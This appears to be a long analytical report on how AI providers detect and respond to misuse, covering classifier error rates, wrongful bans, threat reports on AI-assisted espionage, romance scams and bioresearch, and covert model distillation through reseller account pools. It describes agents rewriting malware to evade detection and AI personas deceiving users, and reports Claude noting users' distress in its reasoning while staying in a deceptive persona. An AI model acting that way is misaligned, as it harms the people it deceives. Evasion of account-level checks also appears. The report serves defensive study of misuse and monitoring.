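| Share of flags that are right | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| Hours of human review | About 2,700 | About 2,500 |
| Malicious accounts banned | 855 | About 86 |
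| Harmless accounts banned | About 100 | About 100 |
| Share of bans that are right | About 90% | About 46% |

The reviewers do nearly the same amount of work but find a tenth as many malicious accounts, so each account takes about 30 hours of review to find, up from about three. More than half of the users they ban are harmless.

Catching more of the malicious accounts would barely improve these proportions. With 1,000 malicious accounts, even if a classifier caught them all, only 9% of its flags would be correct. Reducing the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would make about half of the flags correct. A classifier that works well enough against spam, which is common, may therefore be nearly useless as grounds for accusing someone of planning a biological attack.

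The reviewers' 1% error rate is also optimistic, because they would have to recognise almost all of the classifier's mistakes. If they see only the text that misled the classifier, it may mislead them too. A reviewer who can see months of the account's activity, or ask the user a question, has a better chance of noticing the mistake.

### Published error rates

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic report one of the few figures from real use. They ran their final system on live traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of it, while Anthropic's earlier system had refused 0.38%. Most of the flags were probably false, because serious attempts to get help with weapons are rare.

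The 0.05% refers to traffic, while the invented example counts accounts. If every exchange had an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag, a harmless user with 1,000 exchanges would have a 39% chance of getting at least one, so a single flag is poor grounds for a ban. That would still be true in practice, where a virologist would get many more false flags than a history teacher.

Cunningham and colleagues also had people attack the system for more than 1,700 hours. Nobody found a single method that got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This is good evidence that a general method is hard to find, but it doesn't show what share of real misuse the system would miss.

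Some academic tests have found much weaker protection. In one test, *Conf-Guard* (2026) set Llama Guard 3, a classifier that anyone can download, to refuse no more than 1% of harmless requests. Working from users' prompts alone, without the conversation history, the classifier let 98.88% of attacks through. Allowing 5% false refusals reduced this to about 80%. The paper's own method, designed for conversations with several turns, still let 89% through at the 1% setting, or 84% if it could also read the answers. The margins of error were as wide as ten percentage points, and large providers have stronger classifiers than Llama Guard 3. But the test shows how much protection a classifier can lose when it has to let nearly all harmless requests through.

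Some common summary scores, such as AUROC, hide this loss. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless request. A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks at the low false-positive rate that a public service needs. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) recommends reporting how many attacks of each type a detector catches at a fixed, low false-positive rate, and measuring false positives on realistic traffic.

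Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards sent requests to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. An average can hide heavy blocking in particular fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% with the safeguards on. This result predates the August update to the biology classifier.

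Anthropic says that by September its false-positive rates were lowest for the classifiers covering biology, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and frontier model development, but it doesn't publish the rates. It gives this as background to a rule that customers pay for requests these classifiers block before the model answers, so an honest customer can be charged for a request blocked by mistake.

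### What the content cannot settle

Better classifiers won't remove all of these errors, because an honest user and a criminal may type the same request. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in 2026, it sorted security requests into four categories. It prohibited uses such as ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders, and allowed clearly benign work, such as fixing known flaws. Two dual-use categories fell between these. The high-risk one included writing exploits and testing whether an intruder could break in, which security professionals do every day. The low-risk one included scanning publicly accessible systems.

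Anthropic said that legitimate and harmful work in the high-risk category differ in who is doing it and with what authorisation. A user can state both in a prompt, but a classifier cannot check whether the statement is true. Anthropic therefore blocked this work on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust. It also blocked many low-risk requests as what it called a safety margin. Some "false positives" are therefore deliberate, and a more accurate classifier will reduce them only if Anthropic also narrows the margin.

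Whether a provider should block a request can change as other models improve. Anthropic tried to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models could not find. Once another widely available model can find the same flaw, blocking the request no longer protects anyone and may prevent a defender from fixing it.

In biology, too, legitimate research can look like misuse. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated snake-venom components that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors exploit this overlap by disguising dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

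### One project in many pieces

Much harmful work consists of ordinary steps. A fraudster may need a website, a translated letter and a spreadsheet, but many honest users ask for the same things. If the requests come in one conversation, a classifier that considers the whole exchange may connect them. If they come in separate conversations, the provider needs the account's history. If they come from separate accounts, the provider must first work out whether the accounts belong together, and a mistake can make the combined activity of unrelated users look suspicious.

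When someone divides a harmful task among models from different companies, each provider has a record of only part of it, so even a perfect review of one company's logs may find nothing wrong. Connecting the parts would require information from other providers or victims. Any step done on the user's own copy of an open-weight model leaves no provider record.

As a system combines longer histories and more accounts, more harmless people will match a worrying pattern by coincidence. A farmer, for example, may ask about fertiliser, a demolition permit and the opening hours of a festival for unrelated, innocent reasons.

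### Wrongful bans and appeals

In the invented example, the process wrongly bans about a hundred harmless users, even though reviewers check every case. A banned user can lose saved work, and a small firm can lose the model its product depends on. Under OpenAI's policy, the company may notify users of a penalty and the reasons for it, and users can appeal by email or through its support service. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI said that a human reviewed appeals against terminated accounts. It also described how it checked its reviewers' work, but gave no error rate for bans.

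A cybersecurity recruiter described a possible false positive in the forum thread *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*. After the recruiter pasted in résumés from applicants for authorised hacking jobs, OpenAI closed the account for "Cyber Abuse". It rejected the appeal with what looked like a form letter and said it would consider no further appeals. This is only the recruiter's account, and OpenAI may have had other evidence, but a false positive is plausible because such résumés would be full of the terms that trigger a cyber-abuse classifier.

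OpenAI has confirmed mistakes on a larger scale. In June 2026 a fault led it to suspend some accounts incorrectly. OpenAI restored access but did not say in its notice how many people the fault had affected. In *Account Deactivated*, the user rvarella complained that the company was denying appeals without explanation after the fault. Someone replied that accounts had been deactivated incorrectly and that anyone still locked out should contact support.

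Google reversed one set of restrictions without deciding each appeal separately. *Request for guidance on Gemini CLI access restriction* came from Show_Waiyan, a computer science student who had lost access to a Google coding tool, apparently after connecting it to an outside program. The reply said that Google was automatically restoring all affected accounts. This is much faster than thousands of individual reviews, but it works only when the provider accepts that a whole group of restrictions should be lifted.

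People who use a model through another company's app may be unable to regain access once they are blocked. OpenAI says it currently cannot unblock an identifier that an app uses for one of its customers. Repeated violations can also lead OpenAI to cut off the app's whole organisation, so one user's behaviour may affect everyone else's service.

Anthropic publishes more about reversals than OpenAI does. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans. In the first half of 2025, it banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and overturned 1,000 bans. About 3% to 4% of appeals succeeded in each of these periods and in late 2025. Online platforms in the EU reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged internally over two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services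 Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Those decisions include the removal of single posts, so the gap doesn't prove that Anthropic rejects too many appeals, but it is large enough to need an explanation.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports, but not for bans, appeals or reversals. The company reports on complaints from EU users in separate spreadsheets, where it counts some warnings as suspensions, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

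EU law also lets users take some disputes to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of account suspensions, platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content it needed to review the decision. AI companies could have the same difficulty, especially where they have deleted the conversations to protect privacy. Keeping the disputed material until the appeal ends would help both the accused user and the investigators.

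Few banned users appeal, so a provider can't tell from reversals how often it bans the wrong people. It could get a better estimate by giving a random sample of its bans, including those without an appeal, to reviewers who don't know the original decision. It could then publish the share of bans they would reverse.

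## What threat reports reveal about malicious users

After banning an account, investigators can review its history to see what the user was trying to do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish some of what they find in threat reports. Most of these reports describe a handful of striking cases, but in June 2026 Anthropic published a study large enough to show patterns.

### A year of banned accounts

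*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study includes only accounts whose methods investigators knew in enough detail, so it leaves out some that Anthropic banned for hacking. The team summarised what each account had done and matched it to attack techniques in ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the non-profit MITRE. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

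Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks or write tools for them. Few used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one compromised machine to others on the same network.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
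| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

The last figure doesn't show how many attackers moved through a network, because it excludes anyone who did so by hand or with another company's model.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user posed, how much the model had contributed, and the actual or possible harm. Security risk formulas usually multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. A user who had built working malware but not yet attacked anyone could then score zero. Adding the points gives such a user a score above zero, but it also means the score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

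The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. If the attackers had not changed at all, detection could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic's chance of catching a riskier account, relative to its chance of catching any other, had grown about two and a half times. For example, Anthropic might have gone from catching 30% of both groups to catching 76% of the riskier accounts and still 30% of the rest. That would be a very large improvement in so short a time, so some of the rise is probably real. It is hard to say how much, because the study included only accounts that left enough detail, and someone who works inside a victim's network through Claude leaves a lot.

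### Why counting techniques no longer works

Security teams used to treat a long list of techniques as a sign of an experienced, well-funded group, because each technique took time to learn or money to hire someone who knew it. A model can now supply much of that knowledge on request. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic's summary of its study, reports that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20.

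The number of techniques is also a weak predictor of risk. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.27 between the two, so the number accounts for about 7% of the variation in risk scores. The choice of tool was no better a predictor. Four-fifths of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but users who kept to the chat interface or the API were about as risky as those who misused it.

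The clearest example is GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for the group behind an espionage campaign that the company disclosed in November 2025. The group got the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 ATT&CK techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. GTG-1002 was more dangerous because it had connected Claude Code to hacking tools and let the agent carry out most of an attack, with people stepping in at a few points. ATT&CK has no entry for handing the work to an agent, so an attacker who copies scripts out of a chat window one at a time can have the same technique count as one who runs an agent against thirty companies at once.

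The stage at which an attacker used Claude was more informative. The 54 accounts that used it for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample. Anthropic's scoring method may explain part of this gap, since it gives heavy weight to activity inside a victim's network. Anthropic also expects the stage of use to become less informative, because less skilled attackers are starting to use AI for lateral movement too. Between the two half-years, the use of Claude to find valid accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

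The system an attacker builds around the model may last longer as a warning sign. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is developing detectors for long automated runs in which the model acts on its own results and chooses the next step. These detectors will also flag some honest programmers, because they too leave agents running for hours.

### Three cases from September 2026

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's September report, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic warns that these are its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. Three of them show how much a provider's view of an operation can differ from the victims' view.

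GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage group. Anthropic considers its evidence consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and spent several days studying a stolen drone vision system.

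The group used AI at every stage. Some of its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, altered it until they couldn't. Attackers used to have to do this work themselves, which gave defenders some time after each discovery. The human operators mostly stepped in to refine the instructions.

The group reached some of its targets by compromising at least three companies that run guest WiFi for hotels. A guest who received malware this way had no reason to connect it with the theft of a drone company's email. The drone company could find traces of the theft in its own systems but not the list of other targets. Anthropic could see the targets, the tools and the automated repairs together, but not early enough to prevent the thefts it describes.

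Victims of the dating-app studio, which Anthropic calls GTG-15001, were talking to the model itself. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people, with an average of at most about 94 AI messages per person. About three-quarters of the profiles a user saw were AI personas. The rest belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to do what Claude could not, such as make live video calls and follow users on social media. Users who wanted proof that the app was genuine could therefore sometimes get it.

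Each user saw only a few profiles, but Anthropic could see that the same studio ran thousands of characters that were instructed never to admit they were automated. The studio had also used Claude to build the apps, and its documentation described features that behaved differently during app store review.

Anthropic's safeguards did not always act on the available evidence. In a few of the sampled exchanges, Claude mentioned the harm in its written reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness or distress, but stayed in character in its replies. Anthropic does not estimate what the users lost, so the numbers measure the scheme's reach but not its harm.

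The biology cases have no identified victims. If the research led to an accident or an attack, the people affected would have had no warning. Anthropic saw the work at the planning stage, in the scientists' unpublished grant applications, study designs and progress reports. One researcher outside the United States worked for several weeks, over thousands of messages, on a project about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers restricted this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that these models had given mainly clerical help with data, ideas and study design.

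Another scientist, a customer of an unauthorised reseller, used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft a whole grant application in about an hour. The application was about how poxviruses evade the immune system, and the classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. A third researcher, who was redesigning toxins for a national programme, told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. That is suspicious, though scientists also have ordinary reasons for keeping unpublished work quiet.

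Anthropic banned the toxin researcher's accounts for using Claude from a country where it doesn't offer its models. The company could establish where the researcher was but not what the research was for. The same work from a supported country might not have led to a ban. Bans had little lasting effect on the platform behind the chikungunya application. Its operator returned within days under new identities, and then changed the service to send sensitive questions to other companies' more permissive models.

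These cases are weak evidence of how common such research is. To gauge that, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of states it regards as adversaries and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic doesn't say how many had that potential or how many accounts it searched, and it chose institutions that already worried it, so the result can't be used to estimate a rate for biologists in general. It does suggest that a rule treating every virologist at such an institution as a weapons researcher would be wrong most of the time.

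### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft report

OpenAI's reports from 2026 deal mostly with fraud and propaganda. The February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), found that malicious users typically combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several models for different parts of the work. One network, probably based in Cambodia, bought social media advertisements aimed at young Indonesian men. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a receptionist, and human workers then took over on the messaging app Telegram, using ChatGPT to write and translate. The dating-app studio divided its work similarly, using Claude for conversation, another model to suggest replies to its paid workers and a third for pictures.

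A refusal by one provider may therefore achieve little. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports, which suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports described a much larger effort, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI would probably not have learned about this larger effort if the user had edited the reports elsewhere.

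In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation and an Iranian one. The Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre's local employees apparently believed they were doing honest research, and that much of what it published was their own work. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, but also to help make fake leaked documents.

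OpenAI placed the Russian operation in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence campaign spreads. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level. Four months earlier, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) had described two Chinese campaigns that used ChatGPT to produce the posts and cartoons themselves. Both fell in Category One, the lowest, and most of their posts got little or no response. Three campaigns are too few to prove anything, but they fit an observation from February that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to how popular the posting accounts were.

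Google can see more of what happens to victims because it owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins. CyberInsider reports that Google's September 2026 findings drew on Mandiant's cases, Google's tracking of attackers, and activity on Google's own platforms. In one case, a criminal using a group of AI agents took less than six hours to build and launch a large operation for stealing login details. SecurityBrief reports that Google disabled accounts and other assets linked to several campaigns of this kind.

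Microsoft also sees attacks from the victims' side, through Windows, its email service and its security products. Anthropic notes that Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on the hotel WiFi method that GTG-20006 used, which Microsoft called CaptiveCrunch. That report covers the theft and how the malware was delivered. Anthropic's report, published two months later, also describes the AI system that kept rebuilding the malware.

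### How much AI adds to attackers' abilities

Google and Anthropic both describe a large change in hacking since 2025. That year Google found the first malware that called a language model while running, and described the method as "still nascent". In February 2026 it saw attackers only "beginning to show interest" in building AI agents. By May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular report from its threat intelligence group, was describing "industrial-scale application" of generative models. The November edition, whose title includes the phrase "crosses a significant threshold", reported that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to groups of autonomous agents.

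Similarly, in November 2025 Anthropic described one suspected state group that had automated most of an attack. By September 2026 it had found the same method among every type of attacker it investigated, including the lone hacktivist with the stolen API keys, who tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14.

OpenAI's conclusions are more restrained. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found that malicious users were adding AI to their existing ways of working to become more efficient, and OpenAI's 2026 reports describe much the same thing. The difference may be due more to the kind of misuse OpenAI writes about than to a real disagreement. A hacking group needs skilled labour, which a model can supply. A propaganda campaign or a scam also needs people to pay attention, and easily produced text doesn't make them do so. Anthropic likewise found that most of the material in its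 own influence cases drew little or no genuine engagement, and that it reached the most people where state media broadcast it.

Even in hacking, AI has mainly made attacks cheaper and faster. None of the cyber operations in the September report relied on a kind of attack new to defenders. People still chose the targets and decided how to make money from what they stole, and in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step. When Anthropic writes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", it means that familiar attacks now take fewer people and less training.

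Nobody has measured how much more damage this causes. Anthropic calls the extra speed, scale and depth that AI gives an attacker "uplift", but its investigators never see the same attacker working without AI. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, as saying that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" and that they have benefited. That assumption is reasonable for someone defending a network, but it doesn't distinguish a criminal who translates an email from one who automates a break-in. The reports are good evidence that attackers gave AI more of the work in 2026 than in 2025, but much weaker evidence of how many attacks would have failed without it.

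### Who gets into the reports, and who can check them

Threat reports cover only the malicious users whom a provider has caught and chosen to write about. Careless users are easier to catch. Some workers in the Cambodian scam network gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice, according to OpenAI, and Anthropic says that open malice in biology usually suggests a user who is not very sophisticated. Providers are also more likely to publish dramatic cases. The first bias makes malicious users look less capable than they are and the second makes them look more capable, so readers can't correct for the bias simply by discounting everything they read.

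Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, among the operations in its September report. Selection also makes this reassuring result harder to interpret. The extra safeguards on those models may have kept attackers away, but the few who got past them may also have been better at hiding.

Companies also have an interest in what they report. OpenAI's June report concerned Chinese campaigns that blamed data centres for rising electricity prices and spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. Almost nobody responded to the campaigns, and a company with no stake in the subject might not have published a separate report on them. OpenAI acknowledges that the debate over data centres is legitimate and that the concerns predate the campaigns. But a reader who remembers only the headline may suspect that local opponents of a data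 centre are repeating Chinese propaganda, which would suit a company that needs data centres.

Anthropic designed the risk score in the 832-account study, applied it and published the result. It could partly check that result by having outside raters rescore the accounts from undated summaries. If the rise between the two half-years still appeared, a change in how Anthropic's staff judged cases could not have caused it. Better detection could still have contributed, because the raters would see only accounts that Anthropic had caught. Outside researchers can check Breakout Scale ratings more easily, because they can look up public posts and see how far they spread.

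Outsiders have confirmed parts of some cases. X appears to have suspended accounts from one of the Chinese campaigns independently of OpenAI. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm publicly warned about another scam in the February report, in which fake lawyers offered to recover money people had already lost to fraud. Anthropic also publishes technical traces, such as web domains, that other companies can look for in their own records. This kind of evidence can confirm that an operation took place, but not what the user asked the model to do or how much the answers helped.

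The biology cases are the hardest to check because Anthropic withheld the countries, the research institutions and most of the technical detail. It did so because naming the scientists could put them at risk. That is a good reason, but it means the public must rely entirely on Anthropic's judgement in the cases where a mistake in either direction could matter most.

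## Finding resellers, fake accounts and covert model copying

Banning an account does little if its user has hundreds more, or if a middleman owns it and can move the user to another. To keep such users out, a provider has to work out which accounts are connected and who is behind them.

### How one customer hides behind another

Chinese AI developers, which Anthropic refuses to serve, generally reach Claude through unauthorised resellers, known in the trade as transfer stations. These resellers open accounts under false names, often with fake or stolen payment cards, and forward their customers' requests through those accounts. Anthropic found more than a dozen unrelated customers behind one such account, and they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One was the scientist who drafted the poxvirus grant application. An investigator who assumed the account had one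 user would have blamed that scientist for everything the others did.

Large resellers keep pools of accounts, so that when the provider bans one, another takes over. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. These resellers also spread their accounts across Anthropic's API and outside cloud platforms, so no single company sees all the traffic.

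A thief with a stolen API key doesn't need a fake account, because the requests appear to come from the key's owner. Criminals suspected of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider's best clue is a change in how the key is used, such as when a key that was only ever used for an accounting app is suddenly used to probe a retailer's network. The provider then has to cancel the key without banning the owner, who is also a victim.

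A lab can also hide behind a shell company, as MiniMax did. The shell company's reselling service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, leaving out MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set up the service to collect users' exchanges as training data. That is plausible, but a reseller might also offer only American models because its customers can't buy them directly.

### Model copying on a large scale

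In distillation, a developer sends one model many prompts, saves the answers and trains another model on them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Illicit distillation here means distilling another company's model covertly and against the provider's terms. Because it takes so many requests, it is a good test of whether a provider can find connected accounts.

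In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign in a letter to US senators. According to Reuters, Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

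In its September report, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges from May to July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs in all. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at roughly 190 million exchanges, about four-fifths of them attributed to Alibaba.

The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap, so they can't be added. But if Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June. Anthropic dated its letter 10 June, so it knew about the campaign and still answered most of the requests. It banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic may have left some accounts open to learn more, though it doesn't say so.

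### What a limit on each account would catch

A simple defence is to limit how much each account can use the model. At Alibaba's peak, each account averaged about 860 exchanges a day, so a limit of 500 would have caught that. But the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February averaged only about 670 exchanges per account over their whole length. Anthropic doesn't say how long they lasted, but over 30 days that would be about 22 a day, which a programmer might send in a morning.

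| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs, disclosed in February | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | Not published | Unknown; about 670 in total |
| Alibaba, June letter | Almost 25,000 | 28.8 million | 45 days | About 26 |
| Alibaba at its peak | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | About 860 |
| Zhipu, developer of the GLM models | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | About 280 |
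| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |

These averages assume that every account stayed active throughout. If resellers kept replacing banned accounts, the accounts in use at any moment sent more than these averages. Zhipu's figure may also be too low, because Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to the company in the same period without saying how many accounts were involved. Moonshot would have stayed under the limit regardless, because its accounts would have averaged only 56 requests even if each had sent all its requests in a single day.

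The limit would not have held Alibaba back for long either. 6,000 accounts with 500 exchanges each could still reach the same 3 million a day, and the June letter had already reported four times that many accounts. The limit would also block honest businesses, since an app with many users can easily send thousands of requests a day through one account.

Comparing use with what the customer pays for works better. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, advises providers to look for subscriptions with unusually heavy use and new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit. It reports that Chinese developers save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams. These checks would not flag a large firm on a business contract, but they would also miss an account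 that sends only six requests a day.

### Linking accounts to one organisation

To catch accounts that look ordinary on their own, the provider checks for details they share. Suppose accounts A and B pay with the same card, and B and C log in from the same little-known server. All three probably have the same operator, even though A and C share nothing directly. A rare link is stronger evidence than a common one, because millions of unrelated people use the same email service but unrelated people rarely share a payment card. But if the server turns out to belong to a popular privacy service, that one link may lead the provider to treat two unrelated groups as one and ban both.

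Accounts' behaviour can strengthen or weaken a suspected link between them. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of traffic and were active at coordinated times, which suggested to Anthropic that one operator was spreading the load among them. A prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is harmless in itself, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times.

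The provider still has to find out whose accounts they are. Anthropic says request metadata led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. Metadata that points to a named employee is much better evidence than timing, since any rival developer would want to try the newest Claude. But Anthropic hasn't published the metadata, so outsiders can't check the match.

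Shared resellers make attribution harder. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so attributing all the pool's traffic to Alibaba would have inflated Alibaba's total. Anthropic doesn't explain how it divided this traffic, so the 151 million figure is best treated as an estimate.

Once Anthropic has tied accounts to an organisation, it can ban them together. It also requires identity checks for some accounts it suspects of resale.

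Linking accounts can't reveal a lab that copies a model without having any accounts. The Chinese AI company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who got them from apps and routing services that had logged them. SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, which may be how Anthropic learned of the purchases. If SenseTime had used another company's model for the programming, Anthropic might have had no evidence of them.

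### Customers who never chose Claude

Three of the accused labs allegedly sent their own customers' conversations to Claude. By Anthropic's account, Moonshot forwarded requests from some users of its Kimi models to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Most of the accounts it used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models. DeepSeek picked out people using its models through outside coding tools and relayed requests from some of them to Claude.

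The customers' data went to Anthropic along with their requests. One Kimi user, probably affiliated with China's armed forces, uploaded surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. An engineer at a Chinese state-owned enterprise exposed internal code and working login details from several major companies. DeepSeek relayed requests containing login details for a Russian government database.

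The phone maker Xiaomi instead saved users' conversations with its own models and later replayed them to Claude to produce training data. It did not show users Claude's answers. The conversations were in at least a dozen languages and contained names, contact details and company information from hundreds of people.

These people had chosen a Chinese company and had no reason to read Anthropic's privacy policy. Anthropic says it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers about the relaying. Yet Anthropic's investigators examined some of the requests, and Anthropic described them in a public report. Relaying can also mislead investigators about intent. Engineers building a police surveillance tool in China appeared in Anthropic's traffic as Claude users, but they thought they were using DeepSeek.

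The disclosure led to trouble for Moonshot and DeepSeek in China. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, based on unnamed sources, reported that China's internet regulator was investigating both. According to Stan, the regulator summoned all seven labs and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot, but had not decided on any penalty. Alibaba was not the focus, although its campaign was by far the largest. The regulator seems to have been more concerned about Chinese data reaching an American company than about the copying of Claude. It took the allegation seriously, but its interest doesn't show that it had confirmed it.

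### What the accused and other developers say

The accused companies have said little. None of the three labs named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the allegations, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. In September, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek did not answer a query sent outside office hours, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026).

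After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that distillation was common in both countries, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Both can be true, since a company can distil its own models, but the second argument does not answer the accusation. In Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, a report in the state-run Global Times, the AI expert Tian Feng called the claims against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused less than three months after the report.

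Other American companies have reported similar activity. Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024, according to Just Security. In a February 2026 memo described by TechInformed, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still copying the abilities of OpenAI's models and hiding behind third-party services. Google disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to draw out the reasoning of its Gemini models. All these companies compete with the accused labs, but their separate findings make it less likely that Anthropic misread its own logs.

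The US government's evidence is harder to assess. The NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese developers, including StepFun, which was not in Anthropic's report. They also listed GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although R1 came out in early 2025, months before GPT-5's release that August. This may be an editing mistake, but it matters because readers can't see the underlying evidence and have to trust the agencies' account.

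In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, as SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reported. The three agencies repeated the claim in September. Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign, also published in September, mentions its Opus models but not Fable. Kratsios may have had other information, but nobody has published it.

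### How much distillation helps

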